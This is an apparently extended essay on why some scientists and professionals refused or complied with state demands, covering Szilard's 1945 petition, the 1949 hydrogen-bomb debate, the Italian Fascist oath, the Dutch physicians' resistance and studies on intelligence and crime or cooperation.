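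Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, combined the first and second options. On 25 July he told Groves that the poll and the petitions together generally supported "the present plans for use of the weapon". In his memoirs he wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. But the plan was to bomb cities without a specific warning and to keep bombing as more bombs became available. Only the first option, which 15 per cent chose, clearly allowed that. Only 19 people chose the last two options, so Nichols was right that few of these scientists opposed all military use, but he had no basis for saying that most supported the plan.

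### How the petition missed the president

Szilard wanted to send his petition straight to the White House, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July in a sealed envelope, to be opened only by someone authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July. That day the army issued the order to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August.

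Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to Truman, with comments, because he thought it would help keep scientists' political activities under control. But Groves held them until 1 August and then sent them to Stimson's office, where Harrison put them in a secret file. The Nuclear Museum says that Stimson and Truman were still in Europe. Truman was, but Gest dates Stimson's return to 30 July, so Stimson's absence is not a good excuse.

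Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained the decision in a memorandum the following May. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that scientists could express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was out of the country. The second reason is weak, because the panel had told officials in a few sentences that some colleagues wanted a demonstration and had then advised against one.

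Groves was personally hostile to Szilard. On 4 July 1945, looking for evidence against Szilard, he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard. Dannen's *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces the letter. Archived lists drawn up after the war classify the petition's signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and record when many left the project. Dannen thinks officials used these lists to retaliate against signers, which is plausible but hard to prove from the lists alone.

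Faster delivery of Szilard's petition would probably have changed nothing. Byers believes that Truman had made up his mind on 1 June, while the historian Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that America would use the bomb. Truman could also have said that he had met Szilard's main condition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed them. Szilard could have replied that the terms did not specify whether the emperor would keep his throne or mention the atomic bomb, but his petition had not explicitly asked for either.

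The dissenters had more effect after the war. In the autumn of 1945 Congress considered a bill that would have let military officers run atomic energy and punished serious breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Hogness attacked it in his article, and Szilard and many other scientists campaigned against it in Washington. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead.

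### Why Los Alamos was quieter

Los Alamos had many of the world's best physicists but almost no organised dissent. Byers thinks this was mainly because its scientists were still racing to assemble the first bombs. The army had also banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos.

Oppenheimer also influenced scientists at Los Alamos. The physicist Robert Wilson recalled organising a meeting there, several months before the test, on the bomb's effect on civilisation. Oppenheimer told those present that they should finish the weapon because the world needed to know about it before the new United Nations took shape. His argument, like the Franck committee's, began from a hope for international control, but it reached the opposite conclusion. Many people at Los Alamos trusted him to represent them in Washington, although he was not neutral, since he was helping military officers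 choose the targets.

Szilard asked Edward Teller, a Hungarian friend at Los Alamos, to circulate his petition. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who advised against it. Gest found no evidence that Oppenheimer did more than dissuade Teller, although according to some accounts he banned the petition.

Teller (1945) explained his refusal in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. He wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" and that no amount of protest would save the scientists' souls. He admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and thought the only hope was to convince people that another war would be fatal. He thought using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to do that. He also thought scientists had no special right to decide how the country used the weapon just because they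 had happened to invent it.

Later in life, Teller sometimes claimed that he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. *martian perspectives* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, contrasts this claim with his letter. The historian Martin Sherwin also found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along, which suggests that the letter was not just tact toward his boss. Teller was intelligent and thought seriously about morality in the letter, but he decided to do nothing.

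### How many signed, and who they were

Daniels said that about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff in Chicago voted in the poll, so roughly 225 people were eligible. Ptak puts the number at 250. If the same people could have signed the final petition, its 70 signers were between 28 and 31 per cent of them. The true share was probably slightly lower, because at least one signer worked at the Argonne site, which Daniels left out of the poll, and a few had technical jobs.

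The signing rate at Oak Ridge is harder to estimate. The two petitions there had 85 signatures in total, and some people may have signed both. The laboratory had about 1,500 employees at its wartime peak, but many were not scientists, and the journalist Peter Wyden reports that the army stopped the petition while more people were ready to sign. The rate at Los Alamos was zero because nobody circulated the petition there. That is evidence about Oppenheimer and Teller, but not about what several hundred other scientists would have done.

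Signing was also a poor measure of belief. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and Nickson, signed the final petition. Franck did not sign, although few people had worked harder to prevent a surprise attack.

The leading supporters of direct use were more eminent than the signers. Three of the panel's four members, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence, had won Nobel Prizes by 1945. None of the 70 signers had, though Wigner and the chemist Robert Mulliken later did. At least 22 signers were junior scientists, research assistants or technical staff. The Franck committee included one laureate, Franck, and one future laureate, Seaborg.

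This comparison is unfair to the dissenters, because the government picked its advisers for their eminence, whereas anyone at the laboratory could sign a petition. Comparing people who worked in the same place is fairer. Five present or future laureates were closely connected with the Chicago laboratory that summer: Compton, Franck, Mulliken, Seaborg and Wigner. Two of them (40 per cent) signed the petition, close to the rate among the staff as a whole. Counting the Franck Report as well raises the number of dissenters to four, but ordinary staff had no comparable chance to join the committee of seven that wrote it. Five people are too few to show that eminence made any difference.

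### The hydrogen bomb in 1949

In 1949 many of the same scientists argued about the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon. It uses an atomic bomb to heat hydrogen isotopes until their nuclei fuse. Adding more fuel makes the explosion bigger, with no obvious upper limit. Teller had been fascinated by the idea since 1942, but nobody yet knew how to make it work.

The Soviet atomic test that August made the question urgent. Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, a physicist at his Berkeley laboratory, travelled to Washington in October to lobby for a fast programme, and Teller also campaigned for one. They argued that Soviet scientists could also think of the hydrogen bomb and were probably already working on it. If Stalin got it first, he could threaten America and its allies, and America's atomic bombs might not be enough to deter him. They did not believe American restraint would persuade Stalin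 to hold back. They also thought that ignorance about whether the weapon was possible would not protect anyone, so America needed to find out.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian body, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Eight of the committee's nine members, including Oppenheimer, its chairman, met from 28 to 30 October. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight advised against making that effort. They recommended improving ordinary atomic bombs and producing more of them instead.

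They gave their reasons in two statements. Oppenheimer, the Harvard president James Conant and four others signed the majority statement. They wrote that a bomb of unlimited power "might become a weapon of genocide", because using it would mean deciding to kill vast numbers of civilians. They believed that its danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage, and that if the Soviets used one, America could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They concluded that the hydrogen bomb "should never be produced", and hoped that America could set an example by putting limits on total war.

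Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a Columbia University physicist who had won the 1944 Nobel Prize, signed the other statement. They used stronger moral language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted the president to say publicly that it was wrong to begin developing it. But their policy was more conditional. They proposed that America invite other countries to promise not to build the bomb either. They thought America could probably detect a test by a country that broke its promise, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if necessary.

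Fermi, Oppenheimer and Conant had all advised direct use of the atomic bomb in 1945, and Conant had suggested a war plant surrounded by workers' houses as the target. They were not necessarily inconsistent in opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In 1945 the country was at war, the atomic bomb was almost finished, and ordinary bombing had already destroyed much of Tokyo. In 1949 there was no war to end, and the new weapon might be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. A person could reasonably accept the first bomb because it might save lives and still reject the second because it might take far more.

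Other scientists moved in the opposite direction. Seaborg, who had helped write the Franck Report, missed the October meeting but wrote to Oppenheimer beforehand. He deplored the prospect of a hydrogen bomb, but could not conclude that America should not build it. The Nobel laureate chemist Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes in 1945, said unhappily in January 1950 that America should go ahead.

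Several of them also changed their minds about whether scientists should give such advice. Teller had told Szilard that inventing a weapon gave scientists no special voice in its use, but in 1949 he lobbied officials hard. Oppenheimer's panel said in 1945 that it had no competence in politics, yet in 1949 his committee based much of its advice on morality and foreign policy. Both men seem to have been more willing to respect the limits of a scientist's role when they agreed with the government's plan.

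The Commission voted three to two against a fast programme, but the military chiefs and powerful members of Congress wanted one. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and he soon expanded it. That February, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and 11 other physicists asked America to promise never to use the bomb first. After the Korean War began, Bethe worked on the bomb, partly hoping to prove it impossible. Fermi also helped with the calculations.

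In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, with a force of about ten megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviets tested a smaller weapon with some hydrogen fuel in 1953, and in 1955 they tested one comparable in design to the American device.

Soviet evidence supports Teller on one important point, which is that a unilateral American example was unlikely to stop Stalin. Sakharov's group was already at work by then, and he wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. But Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory that Teller and Lawrence founded at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that America could safely have delayed, because its atomic stockpile was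 so large and it could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. If York was right, following the committee's advice would have put America at little risk, although it might not have prevented the arms race.

Oppenheimer suffered more for opposing the hydrogen bomb than any other member of the committee did. In 1954 the government held a hearing on his loyalty, and the charges included his 1949 advice. Fermi and Rabi testified for him, while Teller and Alvarez testified against him. The Commission revoked his security clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser.

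## What separated scientists who refused from those who complied?

First-rate physicists stood on both sides of the arguments over the atomic and hydrogen bombs, so ability cannot explain who dissented. Cases in which ability stayed about the same while circumstances changed are more informative. In some of these cases, a government made one demand of a whole profession. In others, it made the same offer to two colleagues in turn or came back to the same people years later.

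### The Italian oath of 1931

In August 1931 Mussolini's government ordered every university professor to swear to be loyal to the king and the Fascist regime and to bring up citizens devoted to country and regime. Anyone who refused would lose his chair. That winter the education minister, Balbino Giuliano, announced that 12 of 1,225 professors had refused.

The figure of 12 refusals suited the government because it was believable but still small enough to mock. The historian Renzo De Felice later counted 19. Signori (2021), in *La svolta del 1931 negli atenei italiani*, counts 23, including professors who retired early, stayed abroad or moved to the Catholic University in Milan, where the oath was not compulsory. Scarantino writes in *Gli undici erano decine* that the true number was higher than 12 but that nobody has established it. The biologist Luigi Gorini, who gave up his own post,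 remembered about a hundred refusals, but he was probably including junior staff, who came under the rule in 1933. Even by Signori's count, 98% of professors complied.

Most of the professors who took the oath were not convinced Fascists. In 1928 a Fascist writer complained that only 2 per cent of professors supported the regime, though he was calling for a purge and so had reason to exaggerate. In 1925 more academics at Florence than at Rome or Turin had signed an anti-Fascist manifesto by the philosopher Benedetto Croce. Guarnieri (2024) points out in *L'Ateneo durante il regime fascista* that nobody at Florence refused the oath six years later. The signatories had probably not changed their minds about Fascism, but nobody had automatically lost a job for signing the manifesto.

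The mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita and the anatomist Giuseppe Levi, two eminent scientists who had signed Croce's manifesto, left a record of how they decided whether to take the oath. *To Sign or Not to Sign* (Goodstein, 2018) quotes letters in which Levi called the oath "an intolerable humiliation". Levi-Civita repeatedly redrafted a letter to his rector, looking for words that would let him swear and still dissent in private. Both men signed at the end of November. Levi feared for his family's income and his passport, and he did not want to abandon his students, three of whom later won Nobel Prizes. The students applauded when he explained why he had given in.

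Vito Volterra, a mathematician as distinguished as Levi-Civita, refused. He was 71, and Levi-Civita was 58. Scarantino notes that nearly all the known refusers of 1931 were close to retirement and kept their pensions. The clearest exception was the young legal historian Edoardo Ruffini Avondo, who lost his living and started again as a lawyer in the church courts. Older German scientists also joined the Nazi Party less often than younger ones, and in both countries the older men had less to lose.

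Conviction still mattered, because most old professors signed the oath too. Fabio Luzzatto, who taught agricultural law in Milan, refused, saying it would be a lie to swear to something he did not believe. The government dismissed him. Pomante uses Luzzatto's words as the title of an article about him.

The refusers had no common plan. One of them, the orientalist Giorgio Levi Della Vida, recalled that each man decided alone. The people and organisations that might have coordinated a refusal advised professors to sign. Croce wanted liberal teachers to keep their posts, and the underground Communist Party wanted to keep a foothold in the universities. Time magazine reported that Pope Pius XI told Catholic teachers they could swear with only the usual reservations about the rights of God and the Church.

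Levi told Levi-Civita that the law would have failed if 50 more colleagues had protested as the two of them had. Max Planck had thought a joint protest hopeless in Germany because too many others wanted the posts. Neither man could test his guess, but Levi's has some support, because a few hundred vacant professorships would have been hard to fill. Carlo Scorza, who ran the Fascist party's student organisation, wrote to Mussolini in July 1931 that anti-Fascist professors were almost never the least able, and that some hasty replacements had turned out badly.

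### The Dutch physicians

In December 1941, the German occupiers of the Netherlands set up a Chamber of Physicians, and thousands of doctors signed a letter of protest that month. Membership would have required them to follow Nazi rules on racial screening and to stop treating Jews, according to the University of Northern Iowa's *Julius de Clercq Zubli*.

The doctors were well organised by then. *Inventaris van het archief van de Nederlandse Maatschappij tot Bevordering der Geneeskunst* (Bervoets, 1982) records that in 1942 the occupiers ordered the national medical association to merge into the Chamber, and the association's board resigned and began to organise resistance. An underground network called Medisch Contact told doctors what to do at each step. Almost all of them followed its advice, according to the historian Loe de Jong in *The German army or the Dutch authorities*. They left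 the registration forms blank and refused to pay the Chamber's fees.

Early in 1943 the occupiers fined a few doctors 1,000 guilders each, a large sum. A lawyer then noticed that the ordinance let doctors leave the profession, and with it the Chamber, by written declaration. On 25 March about 6,200 physicians did this, 97 per cent of the country's doctors according to Bush (2012). They covered the word for "physician" on their nameplates and wrote to the Chamber's president that they had stopped practising.

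People often call this a strike, but De Jong says that the doctors went on seeing patients and that the two sides reached a compromise after about a week. The doctors uncovered their nameplates, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the occupation government, stopped pressing them to act as members. Time's *Medicine*, a wartime report, claimed that the doctors closed their offices and that the country had almost no medical care for weeks. De Jong's version is more believable because he wrote after the war as a historian of the occupation, while Time depended on whatever news got out.

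The danger was real, however. In July 1943 Reuters reported that the Germans were sending hundreds of doctors to concentration camps and seizing their property (*Dutch Doctors’ Warning to Nazis*, Papers Past). The doctors had issued another manifesto, this time about forced labour and hunger. TracesOfWar's *Dit is hoe honderden artsen tijdens de Tweede Wereldoorlog in Kamp Amersfoort* (2023) confirms that hundreds of doctors were held at Kamp Amersfoort. FEE, an American free-market foundation, counts only 100 arrests.

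FEE goes too far when it also credits the doctors with stopping Nazi plans for medical killing in the Netherlands. The doctors protected the independence of their profession, which was worth doing, but they could not save the patients of a Jewish psychiatric hospital at Apeldoorn. In January 1943 the Germans emptied the hospital and sent more than a thousand patients to their deaths at Auschwitz. By the end of the war the Germans had murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

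### Why the Dutch refused and the Italians did not

Neither higher intelligence nor greater courage alone can plausibly explain why Dutch doctors and Italian professors differed so widely, with a gap between 2 per cent and 97 per cent. In October 1940 the occupiers had told Dutch officials, including university teachers, to declare whether they had Jewish ancestors, and almost all filled in the form. It looked like harmless paperwork, each official received it separately, and no organisation was telling them to refuse.

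By 1943 the doctors had an organisation and a legal way out that let them keep working. They could also see that Germany might lose the war. Their opponent was a foreign occupier, so patriotism favoured refusal, whereas the Italian government could present its oath as a patriotic duty. The doctors were also very hard to replace. De Jong writes that social pressure from patients and neighbours forced a few reluctant doctors to join in, so not all of the 97 per cent were acting on conscience.

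Dutch students provide a closer comparison, because they all faced the same demand in the same month. In the spring of 1943 the occupiers required every student to sign a promise to obey the law and do nothing against Germany. A student committee, the Council of Nine, campaigned against signing, and 86 per cent of nearly 15,000 students refused. The Catholic University of Nijmegen closed so that nobody could sign there. At Delft, where the professors voted to advise students to sign, most still refused, but a quarter signed, compared with a seventh nationally. The professors' advice may explain the difference, but Delft was a technical university and its students may have differed in other ways.

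The occupiers then ordered the male students who had refused to sign, about 9,000 in all, to report for transfer to Germany. More than 5,000 went into hiding but almost 4,000 obeyed, so many people who would refuse to sign would not become fugitives.

| Group | Demand | Share refusing | Cost of refusing | Organised advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian professors, 1931 (Signori) | Swear loyalty to the Fascist regime | 1–2% | Loss of the chair, usually with a pension for older men | Mostly to sign |
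| Dutch physicians, 1943 (de Jong; Bush) | Belong to the Chamber of Physicians | About 97% | Fines for a few, later camps for hundreds | To refuse |
| Dutch students, 1943 (de Jong) | Promise obedience | 86% | Transfer to Germany or life in hiding | To refuse, except from the professors at Delft |

The risk of refusing does not predict the ranking, since the Dutch risked more than the Italians and refused far more often. The organised advice fits better, although a comparison of three groups in two countries cannot separate its effect from that of foreign occupation. Organisation can also produce compliance, as it did in 1933 when the leaders of German dentistry used their organisation to bring the whole profession into line behind Hitler.

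### Colleagues who chose differently

Otto Krayer, a 33-year-old lecturer in Berlin, had no organisation supporting him. In June 1933 the Prussian education ministry offered him the chair at Düsseldorf that had belonged to Philipp Ellinger, who had been expelled. Krayer was not Jewish, and accepting would have made his career, as the purge made the careers of many others.

He turned the chair down, and when an official seemed to have misunderstood him, he wrote to explain that he considered the exclusion of Jewish scientists an injustice. Taking the post would trouble him so much, he said, that he could not teach with the enthusiasm the work required. He wrote that he would rather give up a position that suited him than let people draw a false conclusion from his silence. Within days, the ministry barred him from universities, state libraries and scientific institutions. At the end of the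 year he left for London with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. He later taught in Beirut and at Harvard, where he headed the pharmacology department for many years.

Krayer's refusal ended his career in Germany. He went on to an excellent career abroad, but he could not have counted on that when he wrote the letter. Otto Girndt took the chair against the faculty's wishes, so the two men fit Aaronson's picture of principled first-rate scientists and ambitious second-rate ones fairly well.

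Other pharmacologists of Krayer's quality stayed. Wolfgang Heubner, who directed the Berlin institute where Krayer worked, also despised the regime but kept his chair throughout its rule. *The German Pharmacological Society during the Nazi regime (1933–1945) and its resurrection* (Goebels, Wolters and Seifert, 2025) profiles both men among the society's important figures. Those who complied more than Heubner usually escaped lasting consequences. Schneider and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 institute directors whom the Allies removed for political reasons in 1945 and 1946 later directed an institute again.

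Charlotte Pommer, one of Heubner's doctoral students, joined Hermann Stieve's anatomy institute in Berlin in 1941. Stieve, a leading anatomist, dissected the bodies of people the regime had executed. In December 1942 Pommer recognised members of the resistance on the dissecting tables. She resigned at the end of March 1943, according to the biographical article *Charlotte Pommer*, while Stieve continued. Both knew where the bodies came from. She was 28 and gave up a junior post, whereas he would have had to give up the research that had made his name.

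Refusing was sometimes less risky than people assumed. Alexander (1949), in *Medical Science Under Dictatorship*, reports that most of the experts who chose victims for the "euthanasia" programme were professors of psychiatry. They never saw the patients, and one of them judged 2,109 questionnaires in less than three weeks. Karl Kleist, a professor of the same rank, refused to serve on a "euthanasia" commission and told his students that it would be a crime. Lifton's source for this in *The Nazi Doctors* is a former student, who recalled that nobody punished Kleist. Lifton warns that the student admired Kleist and may have remembered him as bolder than he was. If the story is broadly right, other senior professors could probably have refused too.

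### The Göttingen declaration

In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. His government wanted them for its new army. On 12 April, 18 nuclear scientists answered him in a public statement, now called the Göttingen declaration. They wrote that West Germany would protect itself best by giving up nuclear weapons of every kind, and that none of the signers would help make, test or use them. They did not ask the great powers to disarm, and they accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping keep the peace for the time being.

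Most of the 18 had worked on uranium under Hitler, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Walther Gerlach. Hahn had also served in Fritz Haber's gas troops. He was no more intelligent at 78 than at 36, so something else must explain why he refused weapons work in 1957 but not in 1915.

By then the signers had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and their country was a democracy at peace. No one was going to arrest them, and Adenauer responded by inviting several of them to talk. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, so the signers were refusing work that no one was offering them. Acting as a group of 18 also made each of them safer.

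They also had their reputations to consider, since the declaration made it seem more plausible that scruples had kept them from building a bomb for Hitler. It could still have been sincere. Hahn in particular had been horrified by Hiroshima and had already campaigned against nuclear weapons. But a refusal that required almost no sacrifice in 1957 is poor evidence of what the same men intended in 1941. There is better evidence of steady character for Max Born, who also signed, because he had refused to work on poison gas during the First World War.

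### People who rescued Jews

The best-known attempt to measure character in this period concerns ordinary Europeans, few of whom were scientists. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), the sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis and 126 who had not. The rescuers more often described parents who explained why something was wrong and seldom hit them. They were also more likely to have learned at home that moral duties extend to everyone, not just their own group.

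The study is less informative about education. The Oliners chose the second group to resemble the rescuers in age, sex, schooling and wartime home, so the similarity in schooling is partly a result of that choice. The findings about upbringing rely on people's memories of childhood some forty years after the war, and someone who knows he behaved well may remember his parents more kindly.

In *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000), the sociologists Federico Varese and Meir Yaish used the Oliners' interviews to test a simpler explanation, that people helped because they were asked. About two-thirds of the rescuers had begun because somebody asked them for help. About 96 per cent of the people in the sample who were asked agreed.

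That figure overstates how likely people in general were to say yes, because about three-quarters of the Oliners' subjects were rescuers. The researchers had sought them out, but rescuers were rare in occupied Europe. If one adult in a hundred was a rescuer, a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that about 7 per cent of those asked would have helped, compared with about 0.4 per cent of those not asked. These percentages depend on that assumption, but the gap is large for any plausible figure.

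Asking may not explain the whole gap, because fugitives approached people they had reason to trust, and people who turned a family away may not have mentioned it to an interviewer. Still, being asked probably did matter. People who were asked learned that someone needed help and what they could do about it, and they had to decide. Medisch Contact did something similar for Dutch doctors when it told them exactly what to write and on which day.

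### What is left for intelligence to explain

Organisation and norms seem to explain most of the difference between the Italian professors and the Dutch doctors. Incentives explain much of the pattern within Italy, where most of the men who refused had pensions. Information mattered to Pommer, who saw whose bodies her institute was using, and to the physicists of 1957, who knew what a bomb does to a city. Character seems the best explanation for Krayer, Luzzatto and Ruffini Avondo, who each refused alone and faced real consequences. But "character" is partly a name for whatever the other factors don't explain, and nobody measured it in advance.

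Ability is roughly constant across these cases, so they can show the effect of circumstances but not whether intelligence also has one. At most, they show that circumstances can raise the share of people who refuse from one in fifty to nearly all, without any change in ability. Any effect of intelligence would have to be very large to rival that.

These cases do suggest how clever people use their intelligence when they face such a demand. The Dutch lawyer found a way to refuse with few consequences, while Levi-Civita looked for a way to sign that he could bear. Gorini recalled that Italian academics were at first unanimous against the oath, and that "then came second thoughts, the rationalization". They told themselves that scientists should stay out of politics, and that worse people would take their places if they left. Croce made the second argument too, so it was not foolish. But able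 people can find respectable arguments for either refusing or complying, and many professors found one for complying, which let them keep their salaries.

Scorza, who was hostile to anti-Fascist professors, remarked that they were almost never the least able, which slightly supports Aaronson's view. But most of these professors still swore the oath, so even if ability made professors more likely to oppose Fascism, it did not lead many of them to refuse.

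All these examples are also hand-picked. Krayer is famous because he wrote a letter, and a lecturer who avoided taking a chair stolen from its holder by pleading ill health would have left no trace. The Italian count of refusals nearly doubled once historians examined the reasons for official retirements, which shows how easily quiet refusals are missed. The Dutch doctors are famous partly because they won, and histories of successful refusals will make organisation look more effective than it is.

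Historians could use Italian records to make a better comparison. Scarantino suggests searching the university yearbooks of the early 1930s for hidden refusals. The same yearbooks name the colleagues who stayed, so historians could compare the earlier publications of refusers and signers of the same age and field.

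## Do measured studies link intelligence to moral behaviour?

The historical cases show how circumstances can affect people of similar ability. To find out whether ability itself matters, researchers need intelligence test scores and records of later conduct for large groups of people. Nobody has such data for the scientists of the 1930s, but they exist for hundreds of thousands of ordinary people. On the whole, the data favour Aaronson's idea of a weak positive correlation. People with higher scores commit fewer crimes and, in some settings, cooperate more. It is much less clear that they do so because they care more about others.

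### Crime

Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where military service was compulsory and almost every man took a cognitive test at about 18. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by ...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the scores of 700,514 men to their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among the brothers in the study, those with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and those with at least one averaged 3.8. The paper's conclusion gives the difference as more than a standard deviation, but its own figures give about 0.7.

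A rough calculation from the study's statistical model suggests that about 6 per cent of men with an average score had a violent conviction, compared with 1 per cent of men with the top score. Even at the lowest score, about four men in five had no violent conviction.

Something other than intelligence could produce this gap, such as a chaotic home that both lowers a boy's score and makes him more violent. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size hardly changed the result, but these are crude measures of a boy's upbringing. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share at least one parent and often a home. In the table, a more negative number means a stronger link between low ability and violent convictions.

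| Group | Ordinary comparison | Comparison within pairs of brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 |

The more the brothers shared, the weaker the link became, so family background probably explains part of it. Some of the weakening comes from errors in the test scores, which matter more when researchers compare two people with similar scores. But Frisell and colleagues estimate that these errors alone would have brought the figure for full brothers only to between −0.14 and −0.17. About half of the original association remains in the comparison, but intelligence need not be the cause, because brothers also differ in other partly inherited traits, such as impulsivity.

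A newer Swedish study, summarised in Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods*, followed nearly 500,000 men who had a parent with a criminal conviction. The conviction rate for men in the highest of five ability groups was 18 to 40 per cent of the rate for men in the lowest, depending on the type of crime. Most of the link again remained when brothers were compared, and men without a convicted parent showed the same pattern. The study is only partly independent of the earlier one, because it used the same conscription records and many of the same birth years.

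Joseph Schwartz and colleagues studied nearly all the men born in Finland in 1987 for *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*. On nine different measures of crime, offending fell fairly steadily as intelligence scores rose, though the pattern changed at both ends of the scale. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes the decline as levelling off, or even slightly reversing, among the men with the highest scores. The change at the top is small, but it occurs where one would expect to find elite scientists.

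*Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia entry, reports an overall correlation of about −0.20 between IQ and offending. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in offending that IQ can account for, about 4 per cent.

### Who gets caught

Offenders are convicted only if they are caught. Frisell and colleagues think this explains part of their result, since less able offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under questioning. In *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018) used a large American survey and found that, among people who had committed crimes, those with higher verbal scores were more likely to have avoided arrest. Differences in avoiding arrest could also help explain why young people with higher estimated IQs had fewer later arrests for serious crimes in *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism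 in High-risk Youth*.

Differences in who gets caught do not explain the whole link, however. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested 13-year-olds in New Zealand and divided them into delinquents known to the police, delinquents with no police record, and the rest. The two delinquent groups had similar IQs, and both scored below the others. If clever children had been hiding their offences, the undetected group should have scored higher than the detected one. *Intelligence and Crime* gives a correlation of about −0.22 between intelligence and self-reported offending, no weaker than the figure from official records. But results for 13-year-olds may not apply to adult fraudsters, and adults with something to lose may lie to researchers.

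By contrast, *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016) reports that 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 admitted to more offending than 756 people with an average IQ of 115. The criminologist James Oleson asked the high-IQ group whether they had committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. He recruited this group from a society for people with exceptionally high IQs, elite universities, and British and American prisons. The result is hard to interpret because recruiting in prisons guarantees some criminals, and because he had to estimate some of the IQs from details such as education or occupation.

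Oleson's interviews are more useful as evidence of what is possible. *High-IQ Crime* quotes a prisoner who had an excellent career with a firm of management consultants until he lost his job. He used intelligence in exactly Bostrom's sense when he carried out what he called a feasibility study before robbing his first bank. He had decided to stop after the third bank, but the police caught him there.

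More intelligent offenders may also choose different crimes. In *High tech crime, high intellectual crime?*, Schiks, van de Weijer and Leukfeldt compared the school test scores of 143 cybercriminals arrested in the Netherlands with those of matched groups. The cybercriminals scored higher than other offenders but lower than people with no criminal record.

All these studies have a more basic limitation for the question about scientists, because they count what a state punishes. The officials who organised the deportations carried out German policy, while Otto Krayer's offence was to tell a ministry that it had done an injustice. The tendency to stay out of trouble with the law, which is a virtue in modern Sweden, would have led people to comply under Hitler.

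### Cooperation

Intelligence can make people cooperate more without making them any kinder. The prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players, shows how. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. If they play only once, a selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

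Repeating the game can change what a selfish player does. If there is a three-in-four chance of another round after each one, the game lasts four rounds on average, and two players who always cooperate can expect 12 points each. A player who defects at once gets 5 points, but if the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the remaining three rounds add only 1 point each, for a total of 8. A selfish player who thinks ahead will therefore cooperate. If the chance of another round is only one in four, steady cooperation yields 4 points and defection about 5.3, so the same player will defect.

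*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) compared groups of volunteers that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. The members of each group played repeated games with one another. Intelligence had a large positive effect on long-run cooperation, especially in games where a quick gain led to a later loss. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, had only a temporary effect.

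This pattern suggests that able players understood sooner, or more reliably, that defecting would hurt them later. Fritz Haber's 1917 warning about mustard gas came from the same kind of calculation. Such foresight protects only people who can retaliate. The prisoners at Mittelbau-Dora could not retaliate against Wernher von Braun, so he had no selfish reason to treat them well.

A later experiment makes kindness seem an even less likely explanation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because abler players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, where both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome, abler players tried to force their preferred outcome. This made coordination harder when the two outcomes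 were not very unequal.

Strangers play these games for small sums, and a person who plays them selfishly may still be generous at home. If the gain in cooperation comes from foresight, it is weak evidence about anyone's final goals.

### Cheating and lying

Students with higher intelligence scores misbehave somewhat less. Salgado, Cuadrado and Moscoso (2022), in *Counterproductive Academic Behaviors and Academic Performance*, combined the results of many earlier studies. In their model, a student one standard deviation higher in intelligence scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on misconduct, with other traits held equal. The figure for conscientiousness was 0.28. But their measure of misconduct includes skipping classes and making little effort, which are hardly moral failings, as well as cheating, plagiarism and lying to teachers.

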